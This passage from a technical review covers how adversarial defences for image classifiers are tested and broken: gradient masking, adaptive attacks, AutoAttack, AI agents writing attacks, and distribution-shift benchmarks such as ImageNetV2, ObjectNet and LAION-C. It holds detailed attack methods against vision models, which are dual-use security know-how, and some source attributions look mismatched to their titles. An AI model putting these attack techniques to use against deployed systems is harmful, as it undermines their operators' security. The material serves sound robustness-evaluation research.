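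A rippled surface disrupts the attack in a different way. If the lead is 3 − 0.5d + 0.2 sin(10d), the ripple shifts it by at most 0.2, so the label at d = 8 is still wrong. But the slope is −0.5 + 2 cos(10d). It is +1.5 at the starting point, which sends the attack in the wrong direction, and it has the wrong sign at about 42% of all positions. Estimating the slope from two distant points avoids the problem. The lead is about 7 at d = −8 and about −1 at d = 8, which gives a slope of about −0.5, and the ripple changes this estimate by at most 0.025.

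*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, whose gradient is missing or wrong. Some make random choices each time they run, so a gradient computed for one choice is a poor guide to the next. Others run so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

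### Results that give masking away

Some combinations of results make no sense unless an attack has failed. Athalye and colleagues list five, though they caution that these may not reveal every case:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than a many-step attack. Small steps can reach every image that one large step can, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Someone who has the weights can run any black-box attack as well, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker.
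- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, although the attacker could replace the whole image.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points inside the budget, finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget hardly lowers accuracy.

The third symptom can be checked numerically. A budget of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. A network that always answers consistently gives that grey image one label, so its true robust accuracy at this budget cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a defence whose designers had reported nearly 40% robust accuracy at this budget. Their code took logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which ruined the gradients, but they had taken their falling accuracy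 curve as evidence against masking.

### Defensive distillation and the ten detectors

Defensive distillation, an early and influential case, trains one network, then trains a second on the class probabilities from the first. It divides all scores by a constant during training but not in use, so the scores in use are far larger than usual. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that the method cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

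The tiny gradients explained the low success rate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the scores back down before the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their stronger attacks, published a month later, succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

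Other researchers tried to detect adversarial images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than believed, even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. When the attacks were designed to evade the detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

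One of the ten detectors monitored the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks. It caught 81% of those made with the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack, but also rejected 28% of normal images. An attack tailored to the detector then evaded it completely, raising the average ℓ2 change from 0.169 to 0.227, still too little to see. Another detector worked on MNIST because its digits nearly always have a black border, where attacks left faint marks. The same test found no difference between normal and adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

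The choice of loss also affected these results. One detector ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a loss that had worked on other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. That loss combined raw scores with a quantity computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting suited the whole search. They had to construct a different loss, and a tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly good.

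### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Athalye and colleagues developed general techniques for building such attacks and tried them on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on spoiled gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

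When a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction but uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. In the one-pixel example, the attacker keeps the rounding when calculating the lead but ignores it when computing the gradient. The slope is then −0.5 again, so the pixel moves. Many filters that clean an image before classification return something close to their input, so the attacker can ignore them in the gradient too. The gradients are slightly wrong, and the attack often needs more steps.

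Athalye and colleagues used this technique against thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so they replaced the jump with a ramp when calculating gradients. The defence's designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made afresh as it learns, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The adaptive attack reduced this to 30%. The designers had already found that adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, a sign that the 80% figure overstated the defence's robustness.

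For a defence that makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them at every step:

g(x) ≈ (1/n) · [∇L(x, r₁) + ∇L(x, r₂) + … + ∇L(x, r_n)]

Here r₁ to r_n are separate random draws, such as different ways of resizing the image. The gradient from one draw may lead to a change that works only against that draw, whereas the average favours changes that work against most draws. One of the nine defences resized and padded ImageNet photographs at random. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

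Restarting an attack on a randomized defense doesn't replace averaging gradients over random draws, because every run still follows noisy gradients. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. An attack using one random draw per step left the model with 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and averaging over 40 draws reduced that to 15%.

Diffusion-based cleaning, which uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes, later suffered from the same two faults. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the method's measured robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

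### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and weakened all of them. Twelve of the thirteen research teams replied and confirmed the results. The table gives examples from both re-examinations. Unless marked otherwise, the examples use CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 8/255.

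| Defence | Year of re-test | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generator) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (many small classifiers) | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
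| Diverse ensemble (budget 0.01) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference (blends in other images) | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Not all of these failures involved masking. The diverse ensemble's designers had tested it with attacks of only ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three restarts lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after several repeats.

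Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Adversarial training held up much better. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and could not refute its designers' claims. Adding another defence to adversarial training often reduced robustness. With ME-Net added, accuracy under attack was 32%, compared with over 40% for the same type of network with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the extra component weakened the attack used during training, so the network never learned from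 difficult examples.

### One break from start to finish

The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to destroy gradients. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer holds 0.50 and 0.49, its output is (0.50, 0). Raising the second value by 0.02 switches the output to (0, 0.51), so the next layer receives a very different signal. In a large network, a tiny change to the image triggers many such switches.

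The designers reported 13.1% accuracy for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in these tests. The gradient attacks used only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated. The only black-box tests used examples transferred from a separately trained copy, which the designers considered the strongest black-box attack. At the time, even good transfer attacks usually succeeded less than half the time, so they were unlikely to push accuracy below the claimed 50%.

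The researchers then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. To see why, they plotted the correct class's lead as they moved the image in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%. The lead alternated between roughly constant stretches and jumps, so the gradient described only the small stretch where it was computed.

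Measuring the slope over a wider area can show the overall trend, as comparing distant points does on a rippled surface. At each step, one attack estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random changes with a typical size of 8/255, then moved in the direction it indicated. A hundred such steps require about two million evaluations per image, which takes a lot of computation but no new technique. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the normally trained network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

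### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every network takes skill and time, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack instead applies four attacks with fixed settings, so a designer cannot choose weak ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts:

1. An untargeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
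2. A targeted version of the same attack with the rescaled margin loss.
3. The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

In AutoAttack, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that accuracy was lower than published for all but one, often by more than ten points.

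*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. RobustBench fixes the dataset and perturbation budget for each leaderboard. It admits only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many defences on which AutoAttack would be unreliable. When outside researchers find a stronger attack on a listed network, the site can record the lower robust accuracy.

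A fixed test still misses some weaknesses. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

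### Dummy classes and attack trajectories

A recent defence gets around AutoAttack without breaking any of RobustBench's three rules. It doubles the network's outputs by adding a dummy class for each real one, such as "dummy cat" for "cat". The network is trained to classify adversarial images of cats as "dummy cat", which the program then reports as "cat". Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 2 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. An ordinary attack changes the image until some other score is higher than the cat score, and the easiest way to do this is to raise the dummy cat score. If the scores become 1, 6 and 2, cat no longer has the highest score, but the program still reports "cat".

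*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks both outputs at once. Its loss combines one term for the true class with another for its dummy, and gives more weight to whichever currently has the higher score. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of three versions of the defence, each using a different form of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | New attack, 100 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps |
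|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

On the first version, the new attack typically surpassed AutoAttack within three steps. The defence offers some protection, since the network still classified almost 30% of the images correctly under attack, but Athalye and colleagues measured a much higher 47% on Mądry's much older network.

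Comparing the results of attacks that use different losses would have raised suspicion about the first version. Accuracy was 62.71% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 73.03% under an attack with the Carlini and Wagner loss. Tramèr and colleagues note that these two losses usually give results within a few points of each other, and they traced a large gap in another defence to a faulty implementation of PGD.

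Testers can also record each step of an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, once normally and twice with adversarial training at different budgets. The study recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves and similarly stable gradient directions, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished the networks more clearly. The study covers only one small network on an easy dataset, and no defence that deliberately masks gradients. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but a wildly jumping one, as with k-Winners-Take-All, is still a good reason to investigate.

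### AI agents that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their argument applies well to a fixed tool, but less well to an AI agent that can read about a defence, inspect its code and write a new attack. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents can do this. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and 24 cleaner ones written as exercises for students. In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the research implementations broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations.

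The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations. On its own, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so they can probably break more than 37% now. However, breaking an implementation does not always refute the original paper, because some implementations are simplified or have poorly chosen settings.

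An agent can give a tester extra attacks with little effort, and its successes are easy to confirm by running the network on the altered images. Its failures are little evidence that the network is robust. A more basic obstacle to checking published claims is that the code often doesn't run. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, the benchmark's researchers could get only 46 to run. The others failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

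### A checklist for testing a defended network

The checks below start with those that take the least work. Throughout, the tester should count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the correct figure is 30%.

| Step | What to do | Result that should cause alarm |
|---|---|---|
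| 1 | Classify the same unaltered images several times with the complete defence switched on. | Labels change between runs. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested misclassified clean images 5–10% of the time by chance. |
| 2 | Try thousands of random changes within the budget on a small sample. | They find errors where PGD finds none. |
| 3 | Compare a one-step attack with PGD. | The single step finds more errors. |
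| 4 | Increase the steps and restarts, and try several step sizes. | Accuracy keeps falling, or the loss jumps about without rising. |
| 5 | Raise the budget in stages to the full brightness range. | Accuracy levels off above zero, or exceeds 10% on CIFAR-10 at half the range. |
| 6 | Repeat PGD with a margin loss, and target each wrong class in turn. | The two losses differ by more than a few points. |
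| 7 | Run Square Attack, and transfer examples from a similar network. | Either one beats the white-box attack. |
| 8 | Run AutoAttack, if the defence allows it. | It finds many errors that the earlier attacks missed. |
| 9 | Write an adaptive attack on the complete system: approximate steps without a gradient, average over random choices, and aim at the label that the program finally reports. | It does no better than an attack that ignores the defence. |
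| 10 | Remove the defence and attack the underlying network, then compare it with adversarial training alone. | The defence adds nothing, or lowers robust accuracy. |
| 11 | Give the code and weights to someone who did not design the defence, and perhaps to an AI agent. | They cannot run it, or they find an attack that works. |

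## Measuring accuracy on new photographs, noise and unusual scenes

To measure accuracy without an attacker, the tester gathers labelled images from a new source, runs the trained network on them, and compares the result with its clean accuracy. Both sets must use the same classes, and people should check the new labels, because a wrong label can make a correct answer count as a mistake. The number of new images limits the precision. If a network gets 80% of 1,000 new images right, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain a drop of 10.

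### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The mildest test of this kind uses new photographs that resemble the old ones as closely as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran it on both standard collections in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. By then, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing between designs by their scores on the same test images. The winning designs might have overfitted, suiting those images without being any better at recognising objects.

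For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new test images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original came from. They matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and two graduate students labelled the candidates by the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid online workers then saw grids of 48 images with the description of a class, and marked the images that showed it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet images, so that the team could estimate their selection frequencies too. The team then drew ten new images per class, with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals, to form a set of 10,000 now called ImageNetV2.

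Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the convolutional networks:

| Network | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| cuda-convnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
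| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The order of the models hardly changed. In percent, the new accuracies lay close to two straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

Each extra point on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one, which is the main evidence against overfitting. If later networks owed their higher scores to the particular test images, each extra point would have brought less than a point on the new set. Recht and colleagues leave open the possibility that reuse of the test images inflated every network's score by about the same amount, which would shift the line downwards without changing its slope.

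They also sketch a model that would produce such a pattern, while warning that it may not be the true explanation. Each network has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount on average and vary as much as the old ones, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − v

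with the same v for every network. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this well. For PyramidNet, Φ⁻¹ falls from 2.14 to 1.70, and for cuda-convnet from 1.20 to 0.76, which is the same distance, although one network lost 2.9 points and the other 11.0. The best network's small drop may therefore only mean that it started near the ceiling.

### The dispute over how the new images were chosen

Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. One used images that at least 70% of workers had marked as showing the class, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other used the ten most frequently marked images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On the matched set, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets had correct labels, so the choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14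 points, as much as the full range among the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

The size of the drop depends on whether the matching worked. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that it had not, because ten votes per image give only a noisy estimate. In their analogy, if you flip 1,024 fair coins ten times each, on average one will land heads every time and look just like a two-headed coin until a later flip lands tails. The Flickr pool contained many poor matches to their labels, so a Flickr image with eight votes out of ten was more likely to have got its score by chance than an ImageNet image with the same score. In a simple version of their model, ten votes per image produce a set in which 71% of images follow the intended distribution and 29% follow that of the unfiltered pool.

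Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new images had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Most of the drop probably comes from images whose labels people were also slower to accept, though people do not necessarily get them wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the original and new ImageNet images about equally well. The claim that networks fail on practically identical photographs looks weaker than it did in 2019, but the finding about rankings still holds. Anyone building a replacement test set should have one group of people select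 the images and another check that they are as easy as the old ones.

### Unusual scenes and hand-picked failures

ImageNet photographs often show a single object in a typical position. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to reduce this bias. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 images in 313 categories, with more clutter and more variation in rotation, size and contrast. ImageNet shares 113 of these categories, so researchers can test an ImageNet network on the 18,574 images in them without retraining it. The accuracy of the best networks of the time dropped by about 40–45% compared with ImageNet. ObjectNet's licence forbids using the images to tune any model.

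*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that part of the drop measures failure to find the object, because the networks received whole cluttered scenes instead of the object alone. This objection matters much more for a system that first crops each object out of the picture than for one that classifies whole frames. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) removed the clutter by using computer models of objects on an empty background, and compared a normal view with a rotated one. Half of the rotated images had fooled EfficientNet, a convolutional network. On the other half, people were still nearly 100% correct, while the best network trained only on images reached 82%, so rotation by itself is enough to cause errors.

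ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues report that its makers selected them, in 200 classes, from labelled photographs downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. The photographs are unaltered, but they are not a random sample, so a low score is weak evidence of how often a network will fail in use. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, and accuracy rises steeply among networks slightly more accurate than it. The set is more useful as a collection of hard cases, and it is hardest for networks similar to the ResNet-50 used to select it.

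### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It degrades existing ImageNet test photographs with 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the score and specifies that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and strength before testing.

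Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score divides a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E_s is the network's error rate at strength s and A_s is AlexNet's, then for one corruption

corruption error = (E_1 + … + E_5) / (A_1 + … + A_5)

and the average over all 15 is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. A second score therefore subtracts each network's clean error first:

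relative corruption error = Σ(E_s − E_clean) / Σ(A_s − A_clean)

Invented figures for fog show the difference:

| | Clean error | Errors at strengths 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 54, 64, 74, 84, 94% | 370 |
| Newer network | 24% | 34, 44, 54, 64, 74% | 270 |

The newer network makes fewer errors in fog, with a corruption error of 270/370, or 73%. But its relative corruption error is (270 − 120)/(370 − 220), or 100%, because each step in fog severity adds ten points to both networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks, where relative robustness to corruption barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) warns that research groups have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways, so mCE figures from two papers may not be comparable.

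### Effective robustness

A network with higher clean accuracy usually scores higher on new images too, so a higher score on them doesn't by itself show that the network is more robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images even though it lost 14 percentage points and the first lost only 5.

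Their solution was to measure each network against what its clean accuracy predicts. They took 78 networks trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness, plotted new accuracy against clean accuracy, and fitted a curve β through the points. Effective robustness is the height above that curve:

ρ = new accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Recht and colleagues' linear fit for ImageNet can serve as a rough β. A network with 76% clean accuracy should then score 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 67%, its effective robustness is 2.8 points. A network with 78.6% clean accuracy that also scores 67% has an effective robustness of about zero.

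A positive ρ is no use if the method that produced it also lowers accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images from adding the method to a given network.

Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) explicitly defines it as new accuracy divided by clean accuracy. On the straight line above, networks with clean accuracies of 56.5% and 82.9% both have a ρ of zero, but their ratios are 0.75 and 0.87. The ratio is higher for the more accurate network even though both perform exactly as the line predicts.

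In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques designed to improve robustness did not raise effective robustness (ρ) on unaltered new photographs. Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but their gains were small and unreliable. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, whereas a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lost 0.23.

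### LAION-C: new distortions and a comparison with people

Networks trained on billions of web images have since scored much higher on ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that these collections already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a high score no longer shows that a network can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Training on such collections in effect breaks the benchmark's rule against training on its corruptions.

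LAION-C replaces the distortions used in earlier tests with six that are rare even on the web. They rebuild the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, redraw it in short vertical lines, shift strips and colours as in a digital glitch, cover it with shapes, cover it with patches from other photographs, or brighten and darken alternate squares. The lines and glitches destroy the surface texture that many networks rely on. Each distortion has five strengths. The images fall into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 seconds to answer.

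| | Type | All six distortions | Glitches | Light and dark squares | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | transformer | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| ViT-H | transformer | 57.3% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | convolutional | 54.8% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 20.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 42.3% | 44.4% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
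| Best person on each distortion | | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

The best transformers beat the best people overall. The best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-XXL, roughly matches the best people, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores far lower. Much of the difference between the two convolutional networks must come from size and training data, since ConvNeXt-XXL was trained on LAION's web images and ResNet-50 only on ImageNet. The transformer ViT-H was also trained on LAION, and it and ConvNeXt-XXL are only 2.5 points apart, less than the 3-point difference that Li and colleagues designed the test to detect.

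The comparison with people makes the networks look better than they are in one respect. The patches cover between 66% and 92% of the object, so a network that still answers correctly is probably using the visible background. People and networks also tend to fail on different images, so a network that matches a person's score may still make mistakes that a human supervisor would not expect.

### Thirty-six models and up to 22 billion training images

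More training data seems to explain less of this progress than one might think. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways: random colour and brightness changes, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, new backgrounds, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery. They measured each model's failure rate, which is the share of its correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the six alterations.

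Taken alone, a tenfold larger training set went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold larger model with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually get more data. Fitting both factors together gave

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images at a fixed model size gains only about 2 points. The fit is a correlation across models that also differ in design and data quality, so it cannot show how more data would affect a particular network. Only three of the 36 models are convolutional, too few to establish a separate law for them. The averages below are calculated from Zimmerli and colleagues' results for each type of change.

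| Model | Type | Parameters | Training images | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | convolutional | 20 million | 1.2 million | 52.3% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 26 million | 1.2 million | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 198 million | 14 million | 20.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 307 million | 14 million | 31.8% |
| SwinV2-L | transformer | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% |
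| DINOv2-G | transformer | 1,140 million | 142 million | 10.3% |

ConvNeXt-L ranks between two transformers with training sets of the same size, so choosing between a convolutional network and a transformer makes little difference. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, performed best and outperformed models trained on over a hundred times as many.

People did better here than in the LAION-C experiment. Under the most opaque version of one mask, six volunteers identified 93% of the objects, compared with 26% for ResNet-50 and about 87% for the best two of the five models tested. The volunteers had unlimited time and only ten classes to choose from, the mask left the object recognisable, and the comparison left out the strongest models. One of the two best models was a ResNet-50 trained on images with similar masks. Its advantage shrank when the masks had new colours,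 which shows that training on a particular distortion can make a weak network seem more robust than it is.

### Gradual changes in weather and style

A single average can hide the point at which a network stops working. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and then strengthens one feature at a time. The features are six kinds of weather or dirty air, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, each at five strengths. A filter discards pictures that no longer show the object. For each remaining series of pictures, one can record the failure point, the lowest strength at which the network gives a wrong label.

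Failures increased gradually as snow got heavier, but many networks failed abruptly at one particular strength of the cartoon style, perhaps because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". For paintings, the ranking of the networks depended on the strength of the style. The standard vision transformer, ViT, did better than the others at a low strength and worse at a high one. A buyer who compares networks only in light snow may therefore choose the wrong one for heavy snow.

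Dünkel and colleagues also report relative corruption errors, scaled so that AlexNet scores 1, for networks of similar size trained on the same data. ResNet-152 scored 0.790 and ConvNeXt 0.686. ViT scored 0.926, but DeiT3, a transformer of the same size with a newer training method, scored 0.610. Changing the transformer's training method therefore reduced the error more than replacing it with ConvNeXt would have. VMamba, which is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer, had the lowest error, at 0.574.

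Generated pictures have their own faults. A ResNet-50 classified only 74% of them correctly before any snow or style was added, and the generator may change other things when it adds snow. The benchmark helps identify which conditions to worry about, but its results need to be confirmed with real photographs taken in those conditions.

### Good scores here and bad scores under attack

None of these tests searches for the change that would do most harm to a particular network, and such a search greatly raises the failure rate. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, random changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, many of them obvious, made ResNet-50 misclassify only 7.4% of the images it had classified correctly. Square Attack made another ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify all of them within a budget of nearly 13/255. Zimmerli and colleagues call their alterations black-box attacks, but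 they applied fixed or random changes and left gradient attacks to future work, so their failure rates do not measure robust accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence which attackers had already learned to bypass still gave substantial protection against common, non-adversarial changes such as noise and blur. Someone who tested it only on these changes would have good reason to keep it, but would be wrong to expect any security against attacks.

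Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network like that of Mądry and colleagues on their new CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend line for the other networks predicted from its accuracy on the original test set, so its resistance to attack brought no benefit there. For Mądry and colleagues' network, which had 87.3% clean accuracy, the same line predicts about 75% on the new photographs, well below the 89.7% that an ordinary Wide ResNet achieved.

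Results on video are more mixed. Taori and colleagues took frames from short clips and counted a network as wrong if it misclassified a frame or any of those just before and after it. Networks trained to withstand attacks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such collection and 4.9 on another, meaning they were more robust than their clean accuracy predicted. But their clean accuracy was lower, and the defended versions were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

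## Why training for accuracy produces fragile networks

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images without accounting for slightly altered versions of them, so a robust network and a fragile one can reach the same loss. This explains why training can produce a fragile network, but not why it almost always does, or why an adversarial example made for one network so often fools another. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which could operate together.

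### Near-linear behaviour

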